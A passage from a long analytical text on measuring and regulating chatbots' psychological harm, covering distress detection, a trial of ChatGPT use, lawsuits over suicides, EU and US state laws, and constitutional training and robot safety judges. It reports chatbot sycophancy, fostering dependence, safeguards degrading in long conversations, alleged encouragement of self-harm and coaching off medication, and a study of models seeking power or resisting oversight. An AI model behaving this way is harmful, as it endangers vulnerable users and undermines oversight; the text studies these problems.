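OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rates still applied, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These rates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People would have these problems without it, and some may use it because they are already unwell.

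Rare conditions are hard to detect even with a good detector. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk and an invented detector has a sensitivity of 95% (it flags 95% of those at risk) and a specificity of 99% (it correctly clears 99% of everyone else). Among 100,000 users:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 143 | 998 | 1,141 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 98,852 | 98,859 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

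Only about one in eight flagged users is really at risk, because even though the detector rarely misclassifies anyone, there are 666 people who are not at risk for every one who is. For half of the flags to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.86%. OpenAI describes the same problem and says it accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

The false alarms also make the prevalence itself hard to estimate. Someone who simply counted flags would report that 1.14% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true rate. An analyst who knows how accurate the detector is can correct for this:

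$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

With the numbers above, this gives 0.15%. If the true specificity were 98.9% and the analyst still assumed 99%, the answer would be about 0.26%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in a laboratory test of the detector would nearly double the estimate. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve, which matters for anyone comparing its rates between years.

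A second check can remove most false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy examined the 1,141 flagged users and made its errors independently, it would flag about 135 who are at risk and only 10 who are not. In practice, the errors would probably overlap. A novelist writing a convincing scene about despair could fool both detectors, and so could a man who hides his despair.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. Asking 998 people whether they are all right would take most of them a few seconds, but the same detector would do serious harm if ChatGPT alerted the police instead.

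### Following people over time

To learn how a chatbot affects people, researchers have to measure the people who use it. The largest example detailed here is a four-week trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open topics.

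The participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The dependence scale asks, among other things, about distress at being separated from the chatbot. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers paid each participant $100 and registered their questions and hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result.

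On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes such as holidays or the season. In an earlier one-week experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. The chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group on most days, which is better evidence of a short-term benefit than the fall in their own loneliness.

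Fang and colleagues' clearest warning is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier, saw other people less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. But the participants chose how long to talk, so the result is a correlation. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

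More surprisingly, after adjusting for time spent, people who used text were lonelier and more dependent than those who used either voice. Yet the text version was more supportive. In an exploratory analysis, a language model classified 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. The text version also did more to remind people of the value of human connection.

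A company that graded only the replies would therefore have preferred the version whose users had somewhat worse outcomes. The effects were small, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 for loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4. The trial shows that replies with better grades can accompany worse outcomes for users, but it does not show that kind replies make people dependent, because the versions differed in more than their empathy.

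Adjusting for time probably made the voice versions look better than they were. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If a voice leads people to talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them lonelier, the extra loneliness is part of the voice's effect. A designer choosing between voice and text would want to know the total effect, but the adjusted comparison leaves some of it out. Fang and colleagues did find that the advantages of voice disappeared with heavy use.

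The trial is also too small to reveal much about emergencies. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which would be only one or two people in a group of 981. Most participants also began with very low dependence (the average was 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5) and used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day. People who talk to it for hours every night might respond differently.

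A company could run a much larger trial by adding a survey to its existing A/B tests. It already gives a new model to randomly chosen users, and could ask some of them a month later how they have been. Detecting an average change in distress of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per group, by the calculation used earlier for feeds. Detecting a rise in a rare emergency from 0.15% to 0.20% would take about 110,000 people per group, assuming the company could identify the cases correctly. Most university researchers could not recruit that many people, but a company with 900 million users easily could.

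Such a trial would need consent and a plan for helping participants who turn out to be in danger, and the company would have to keep the answers out of training.

### Risk that builds up over many messages

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that parts of ChatGPT's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer, making its safeguards less reliable. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

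Long conversations would be riskier even without this. If each reply had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong, a conversation of 500 replies would have a 39% chance of including at least one failure. Testing only single replies would show a 99.9% success rate. In October 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

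A dangerous pattern may also contain no bad reply. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he cannot go on, and on Thursday, in a new conversation, asks how to write a will. Helping with a will is normally harmless, and the request is worrying only to someone who knows what he said on Monday.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to deal with this. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in a serious emergency. ChatGPT can use these notes to decide whether a later request needs more caution. In the example, it might help with the will but also ask the man about what he said on Monday.

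OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations. It reported that, within single long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

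The company also graded more than 4,000 summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a false note that someone had been suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later conversations.

This is real progress on a problem that rules about single replies cannot solve. But the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They leave out emotional reliance, which probably builds up more slowly. A user could talk to ChatGPT for an hour longer each month and gradually stop seeing friends without ever sending a message that counted as an emergency.

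### Intervention, privacy and who does the grading

Some users will find a more cautious ChatGPT patronising or unhelpful. A person who says she is exhausted may want to complain for five minutes, and a crisis number could make her feel that she has said something shameful. OpenAI says that its safeguards respond to context and that it tested them on ordinary conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries.

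This is only partly reassuring. The test relied on user preference, the kind of measure that misled OpenAI in April 2025. It also averaged over ordinary conversations, most of which would never trigger a safeguard. In the detection example, false alarms affect 1% of users, so even if they all hated the result, the average would hardly change. It would be better to ask people who had received an unnecessary warning how it affected them and whether they would talk about their feelings again.

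Privacy is harder to protect, because a system cannot detect distress without examining what people write. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In August 2025, it also said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It did send conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could report an imminent threat. The company has since announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted person to be notified if the user may need support.

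These limits are sensible given how many flags would be false, but they will let some people come to harm whom a more intrusive system might have helped. People may also write less honestly if they expect someone else to find out, and the detector would then miss more of them.

The most serious objection is that OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, chose the test cases, trained the model on the standard, ran the graders and published the results, and it has an obvious interest in good scores. In its defence, the company brought in outside clinicians, reported how often they disagreed, published a poor August score of 0.273 and was unusually frank in explaining the GPT-4o update. No outside group could have estimated how many users show signs of psychosis, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

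That last point is a reason to give outside researchers access. Clinicians whom OpenAI recruits to apply its definitions can judge whether a reply meets them, but are less well placed to say the definitions are wrong. Independent researchers could write their own test conversations, choose their own graders and follow real users who agree to take part. If they reached similar results, OpenAI's scores would be much more convincing.

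### The lawsuits

Many people have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, often to GPT-4o. In the documents quoted below, plaintiffs state what they intend to prove, and OpenAI disputes it. Most court decisions so far concern procedure.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that his misuse of the service caused his actions. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), these suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

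In *Order Re* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court judge agreed on 3 February to coordinate twelve cases, including the Raines'. He found that they were complex and suitable for handling together, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. In the memorandum requesting coordination, the plaintiffs alleged that design features including a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability caused psychological dependency. Few of those features would show up in a grade for a single reply.

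Another case concerns how OpenAI writes its harm rules. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine, and that she died as a result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains their argument about the Model Spec, which treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The family says OpenAI therefore knew how to write a hard limit and should have written one for prescriptions. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it had since discontinued. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after her reported death.

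Unlike a ban on fostering dependence, a ban on prescription advice would be easy to state and fairly easy to check. But it would also stop ChatGPT from telling a patient that suddenly stopping a medicine can be dangerous, unless OpenAI wrote an exception for warnings.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also argue that the company used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention, so its internal measures of success could become important evidence.

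In suits over violence by ChatGPT users, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November, it told another court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

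Courts have let some claims proceed. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself could proceed despite a similar case in state court, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reported. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a judge refused to dismiss the claims and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the Daily Journal. These rulings do not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

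Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. Suppose a perfect trial showed that a model raised the rate of some emergency among its users from 0.15% to 0.20%. The model would then have caused a quarter of their emergencies, but the trial could not identify which ones. A family may have evidence that the trial lacks, in chat logs that show what the model said and how the person responded. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often omit many of the circumstances. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

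## Laws that forbid psychological harm

Courts had to deal with mental suffering long before engineers did. A judge who awards damages for distress must decide whether it is real, how bad it is and what caused it. The judge often has to rely on the word of the claimant, who will receive more money if the distress is judged to be worse. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges make much of the law through their decisions, courts responded by requiring proof of something easier to check than the distress itself.

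### How courts limited claims for distress

The limits matter most in negligence cases, where the defendant was careless and did not mean to hurt anyone.

Some courts required a physical injury before they would award damages for psychological harm. In *Payton v. Abbott Labs* (1982), women in Massachusetts sued the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, for the anxiety of living with a raised risk of cancer. The state's highest court ruled that they needed physical harm with objective symptoms, partly to keep out invented claims and claims over mere hurt feelings. The court relaxed this test in 1993 and began to accept other objective evidence of distress.

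Another test is whether the claimant was in the "zone of danger". In *Consolidated Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1994), a railway worker watched a friend collapse and die on a hot day, and their supervisor then ordered the crew back to work within sight of the body. The worker developed severe depression. The US Supreme Court ruled that railway workers could recover for such distress only if their employer's negligence had caused them a physical impact or put them at immediate risk of physical harm. The court feared that without such a limit, employers would face unpredictable and almost unlimited liability. It sent the worker's case back for a lower court to apply the test, but rejected the claim of a train dispatcher who had broken down after long hours under growing pressure. The test therefore excludes distress that builds up without any moment of physical danger, such as the distress of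 the care robot's owner, who was sitting safely at home.

English courts require a recognised psychiatric illness. In *Hinz v Berry* (1970), a mother was with one of her children when she saw a car hit the rest of her family across the road, killing her husband. Lord Denning explained that English law compensates for illness but not for grief or sorrow, which everyone has to bear. She kept her award of £4,000 because she had become ill with depression. Someone whose grief was just as painful but considered normal would have received nothing. The court also needed a baseline to separate the depression caused by seeing the accident from the grief she would have felt anyway.

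The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the illness requirement in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017). Friends and family had testified that a man's personality changed after a road accident, and the trial judge awarded him $100,000 without a diagnosis. The Supreme Court restored the award. It held that claimants must prove a serious and prolonged disturbance, beyond ordinary annoyances and anxieties, but do not need a diagnosis, since the law does not require one for physical injuries.

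Like the care robot's fall counter, the older tests are fairly reliable, since two doctors will usually agree about a broken bone, but they leave out much of the suffering. This may be tolerable for road accidents, because a careless driver does not look for ways to cause distress that falls just short of an illness. But a company that tests thousands of product designs against a legal threshold might unintentionally find designs that cause distress just below it.

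### "Significant harm" in the EU AI Act

Two of the bans in the European Union's AI Act depend on harm. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A company that breaks Article 5 can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

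The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, include psychological harm, which they describe as harder to measure than other harms and may accumulate over time. They recommend judging each case by the harm's severity, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and by the number and vulnerability of the people affected. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

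Suppose a regulator investigates the care robot that warned its owner that patients who complain end up in a nursing home. Under Article 5(1)(a), the regulator would have to show that:

- the robot used a manipulative or deceptive technique
- the technique appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, and led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, such as hiding her distress
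- her changed behaviour caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to
- there was a plausible causal link between the technique, her behaviour and the harm.

The ban can apply even if the maker intended none of this. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate people because this earns better human feedback in training. But under the guidelines, it also depends on whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. The ban would not apply if the woman became depressed because of something else in her life that the maker could not have known about.

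Article 5(1)(b) does not require proof that her ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but the regulator would have to show that the robot exploited a vulnerability due to her age. In a similar example from the Commission, a robot for older people forces them to do things against their will and seriously worsens their mental health. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban because anyone can be lonely, but Article 5(1)(a) may cover a system that exploits it.

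These bans are broader than the court tests. The regulator needs to show only that harm is likely, without a physical injury or a diagnosis, so it could act on the results of a well-designed trial before many people had suffered. But the harm has to come through a change in behaviour. If a chatbot humiliates a user and she carries on exactly as before, the bans do not apply, even if she is deeply distressed, because the system has not distorted any decision.

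The guidelines also treat the two forms of diffuse harm differently. They allow for small effects that add up in one person over months. When harm is spread over many people, its scale counts towards significance, but the effects on individuals should still be "material and significant in each case". In the earlier example of 10,000 care robots, the half-point average rise in distress scores would probably fail this test. A regulator would have a better case if the trial also showed that a few owners had become much more distressed.

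### Medically recognised damage

The AI Act lets regulators stop a practice, while product liability law compensates people already harmed by a defective product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises that law and explicitly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May 2026 from 9 December, which older summaries often give.

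The directive covers death and personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". Its recitals (introductory notes) add that the damage must be medically certified, affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. They refer to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. This is close to the test in *Hinz v Berry*. The care robot's owner could claim if she developed a phobia of going outdoors and a doctor certified it, but not if she was only frightened and unhappy.

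Distress can still affect how much a claimant receives. Once she has proved a recognised injury, she can also claim for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes some of this easier to prove. A company may have to disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

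None of the presumptions covers the damage itself, so they help a claimant who cannot see inside a model but not one whose suffering has no diagnosis. This limit makes sense because a company can reasonably be expected to explain its own software but has no special knowledge of a stranger's mental health, and because almost every popular product upsets somebody.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats AI systems as products, but its recitals say that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A chatbot company might therefore argue that a dangerous reply is only information. A claimant could answer that the system generated the reply while running, and that the recitals recognise that software can cause damage by running. The claimant's reading seems better, because otherwise the directive would exclude much of the harm a chatbot can do. A warning that the chatbot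 may be upsetting would not be enough to avoid liability, because the recitals also say that a company cannot escape it simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

### Laws for companion chatbots

American states have mostly regulated what chatbot companies do instead of measuring distress. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

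China has taken a similar approach in its rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect in July 2026. For China, the table uses the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, and the final rules may differ in some details. The California column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) as enacted, and the New York column follows the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

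| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol with reasonable efforts to detect and address risk, including a referral | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Notices | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; a break reminder every three hours for known minors | Notice that it is not human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Notice that it is AI; a reminder to pause after two hours |
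| Emotional dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in extreme cases |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can sue | Government regulators |

Laws like these have an advantage over a claim for damages because the state can require crisis referrals without anyone having to prove that a missing referral caused a particular death. An inspector can also check for a notice in a few minutes, much as an engineer checks a robot's force limit.

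A company could still comply with much of this without preventing psychological harm. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human. A man who already knows this and talks to his chatbot for six hours every night would see the notice about three times a night, and the company would have complied with this requirement even if he had stopped seeing his friends.

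California's protocol for suicide and self-harm has more substance, but the law barely specifies how well it must work. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, and the state will publish the data. Suppose two companies have a million users each, and 1,500 users at each company express suicidal thoughts during the year. One company's detector finds 1,400 of them and wrongly flags 10,000 other people. The other's finds 300 and wrongly flags 100. If each flagged user gets one referral, the first company would report 11,400 referrals and the second 400. A reader couldn't tell from these totals that the second company had missed 1,200 people, and might conclude that the first company's users were in far more danger.

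An earlier version of the bill would have given the public more information. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it required regular audits by an independent third party and reports on how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The enacted law includes neither requirement. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments had replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result.

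The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts but, as Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out, does not specify which methods qualify. A company could choose a questionnaire, a classifier or a list of keywords, and each would produce a different count.

China's draft goes further and addresses dependence directly, but it also relies on companies' own measurements. A company that classified only a handful of users as extreme cases would rarely have to intervene. Assessing everyone's emotions raises the same privacy problem as OpenAI's detection of users in crisis.

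In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a California law that replaces the 2025 law's provisions on minors with stricter ones, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, a child's account must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and disable the chatbot's long-term memory, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Parents can change these settings.

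These limits affect how the product works, so they are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. They are still proxies for harm, since the trial by Fang and colleagues could not show that heavy use causes loneliness or dependence. A child could also spend two hours with each of three chatbots. Even so, a time limit is easy to check and a parent can lift it, so setting it slightly wrong does fairly little harm.

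### Enforcement so far

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but the law gives individuals no right to sue. An earlier bill would have let people sue if a violation led them to injure themselves or led someone else to harm them physically or financially. Distress alone would not have been enough, so the drafters had returned to something like the physical injury test. In California, people who suffer "injury in fact" can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum spares claimants who prove an injury from also having to prove what it was worth.

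The most prominent state cases have relied on older laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the eight coordinated state suits against OpenAI as an application of consumer law. Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, in January 2026. The state alleges that the chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves, and it calls the products defective, according to The Indian Express' *Character.AI chatbots urged users to self-harm, Kentucky lawsuit alleges*. The company has said it prioritises safety. Character.AI and Google settled a lawsuit that same month over the death of a 14-year-old boy, so that case will not produce a ruling on what the law requires.

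Consumer law lets a state argue that a company misled people about safety, which is easier to prove than any one user's distress. But a company could defend itself by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

Character.AI's later bankruptcy exposed another weakness. The company had voluntarily restricted some features for minors, but *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) warned that a buyer could reverse the restrictions. The company also planned to sell its users' chat histories. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Many of those chats concern mental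 health, so a law that makes companies look for signs of distress should also restrict what they can do with the records.

### Precise rules or broad standards

A requirement to show a notice every three hours is a precise rule, while a ban on "significant harm" is a broad standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance for a rule, while courts do it afterwards for a standard. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because each company needs advice on what a court might decide and each court has to start from the general principle.

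The better choice depends largely on how often the question comes up. If F is the cost of making the law and c the cost of applying it once, a rule becomes cheaper when the number of decisions exceeds

$$N = \frac{F_{rule} - F_{standard}}{c_{standard} - c_{rule}}.$$

Suppose a state could spend $2 million on research to set a precise limit, or $200,000 on passing a general duty to avoid serious distress. If each decision then costs $1,000 under the limit and $10,000 under the general duty, the limit is cheaper overall after 200 decisions. Companies constantly make decisions about chatbot design, which favours precise limits. For example, researchers did the expensive work of setting pain limits for industrial robots once, and thousands of engineers can use the result.

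That calculation assumes that the rule keeps working. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when a rule stops working. The term "misspecification" comes from AI safety research, where it means that a system's behaviour differs from what its designers wanted. A legal rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. An overinclusive rule forbids things it should allow, and an underinclusive one allows things it should forbid.

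New technology can make a good proxy useless. In 1991, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines above a certain processing speed. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, to more than 400 times the original figure. By then, buyers could exceed any limit by linking cheap computers. A two-hour limit on chatbot use could similarly become outdated if children came to rely on a voice assistant that spoke to them for a few seconds at a time all day.

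Precise definitions also make laws easier to evade. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so they did not count as "in orbit". New York's law could have a similar gap. It defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might remove the unprompted questions and argue that the law no longer applied, even if its users were just as attached to the chatbot. Makers of general-purpose chatbots might also try to use the law's exemption for systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

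McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are also trying to word state safety rules, before they pass, so that some of their key products are exempt. The choice between rules and standards therefore affects who decides what the law covers. Lobbyists have the most influence over a precise rule while lawmakers are writing it. A standard leaves more to judges and juries, who hear from the people affected but may know little about the technology. When a law sets a vague duty and relies on self-reporting, the company largely decides for itself.

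Supporters of precise rules can cite an American computer crime law described in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. The law was worded so broadly that, read literally, it made sharing a password with a partner a crime. Prosecutors charged several people under broad readings of it before courts narrowed its meaning. A ban on causing distress could be worse, because a chatbot that discusses grief, debt or a cancer diagnosis will upset some users even when it does so well. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing these subjects, and lonely people would lose help they wanted. A rule about notices is easy for even a small company to follow, and both the company and its users can tell when it has complied.

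Supporters of broad standards can reply that the most serious psychological harm often comes from a combination of features that are each acceptable alone. A chatbot might remember a user's secrets, flatter him, message him at night and gently discourage him from seeing his sister. No legislature could list every such combination, but a court can consider the features together. Broad standards can also last. The Sherman Act, an American competition law in force since 1890, simply declares agreements in restraint of trade illegal, and courts have applied it to industries that did not exist when it was passed.

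Precise rules seem best for conduct that anyone can check, such as crisis referrals, notices and default settings for children. A broad standard is still needed for serious harm that a company causes while following every rule, and courts could develop its meaning case by case, as they did with negligence. A law with only a standard will give companies little guidance until someone has been badly hurt. Under rules alone, a company that has shown every notice can claim to have done everything the law requires, even if its users are doing badly.

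*The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends stating a rule's purpose in the law itself and regularly checking whether the rule achieves it, although according to the paper, agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. For a companion chatbot law, a useful review would survey users about their loneliness, dependence and distress before and after the law took effect, and compare them with similar people in states without such a law. The companies should not run the survey or be able to train their chatbots on the answers.

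## Rules written in words and applied by a language model

A court can apply a word like "harm" to a case that no lawmaker foresaw, but robots could not. In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building in Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed this obstacle. A designer can now write "do not frighten people" and have a model decide whether a reply or an action breaks the rule, without having to define fear in terms of sensor readings. Developers use models as judges in this way both to train a system and to monitor it while it runs.

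### Training on written principles

Developers usually teach a model what people prefer by paying people to compare its replies. Constitutional training, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, replaces much of this work with a written list of principles (the constitution) and a model that applies it. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, illustrate the first steps with a user who asks how to steal his grandfather's wallet:

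1. A model trained only to be helpful drafts a reply, which begins by advising him to make sure nobody is in the house.
2. A model with the constitution in its instructions criticises the draft.
3. The same model writes a new reply that follows the constitution, in this case a refusal.
4. The developer collects many questions with their revised replies and trains the final model to answer in the same way.

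The full method continues with preference learning. The judge reads two replies to the same question and picks the one that fits the constitution better. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. In the standard version, the chance that the judge prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the judge picks A three times out of four, the two scores should differ by about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write replies with high scores.

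Suppose a designer trains the care robot's speech this way, and one question is what to say to an 82-year-old who wants to go for a walk on an icy day. The draft describes how badly a broken hip can end. The critique says this could frighten her out of walking at all, and the revision suggests wearing boots with good soles.

The wording of a constitution can greatly affect how a model behaves. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on three constitutions: a general one about being helpful and harmless, one based on Aristotle's account of a virtuous agent, and one that made the model subordinate to human authority. The subordinate models were the least likely to seek power or resist oversight, but the most likely to help users with things like bullying, misinformation and crime. The experiments stopped after step 4, so preference learning might change the size of these effects.

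Del Pinal and colleagues also noticed that most ethical outlooks give the same answer to a would-be thief, so training on such questions may teach a model little of what is distinctive about its constitution. The same problem applies to distress. A constitution could forbid humiliating people and still do little to prevent it if the training questions were all about theft and weapons.

### Checking an action before it happens

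A designer can also have a language model check a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, the model receives a set of rules, a camera image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and must decide whether the instruction violates the rules. It must also give a reason, name the rule and suggest a fix. In one example, a robot chef is instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model identifies a fire hazard, cites the relevant rule and proposes turning off the stove first.

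The researchers tested this on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the robot's main model into a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. With each of several rule sets, the judge caught all seven commands. A judge with no rules caught five, and caught all seven once it was prompted to reason step by step and warned about trickery. The test was small, and the results are better evidence for a second check than for written rules.

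One set of 64 rules from the same project does mention distress. Its second rule is to "avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans", and its third is to promote safety by sharing reminders when appropriate. The care robot's warnings about ice follow the third rule and may break the second, and the judge would have to decide between them from one image and one instruction. It could do this well only if someone had also told it that the woman has not been out for a month. A designer who writes the rule in words does not have to define distress, but the judge still needs evidence of it.

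### The ASIMOV benchmark

The DeepMind researchers built ASIMOV, a collection of almost three million instructions, to test how well models judge such cases. About a tenth are based on ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model proposed a change that would make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule to prevent the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

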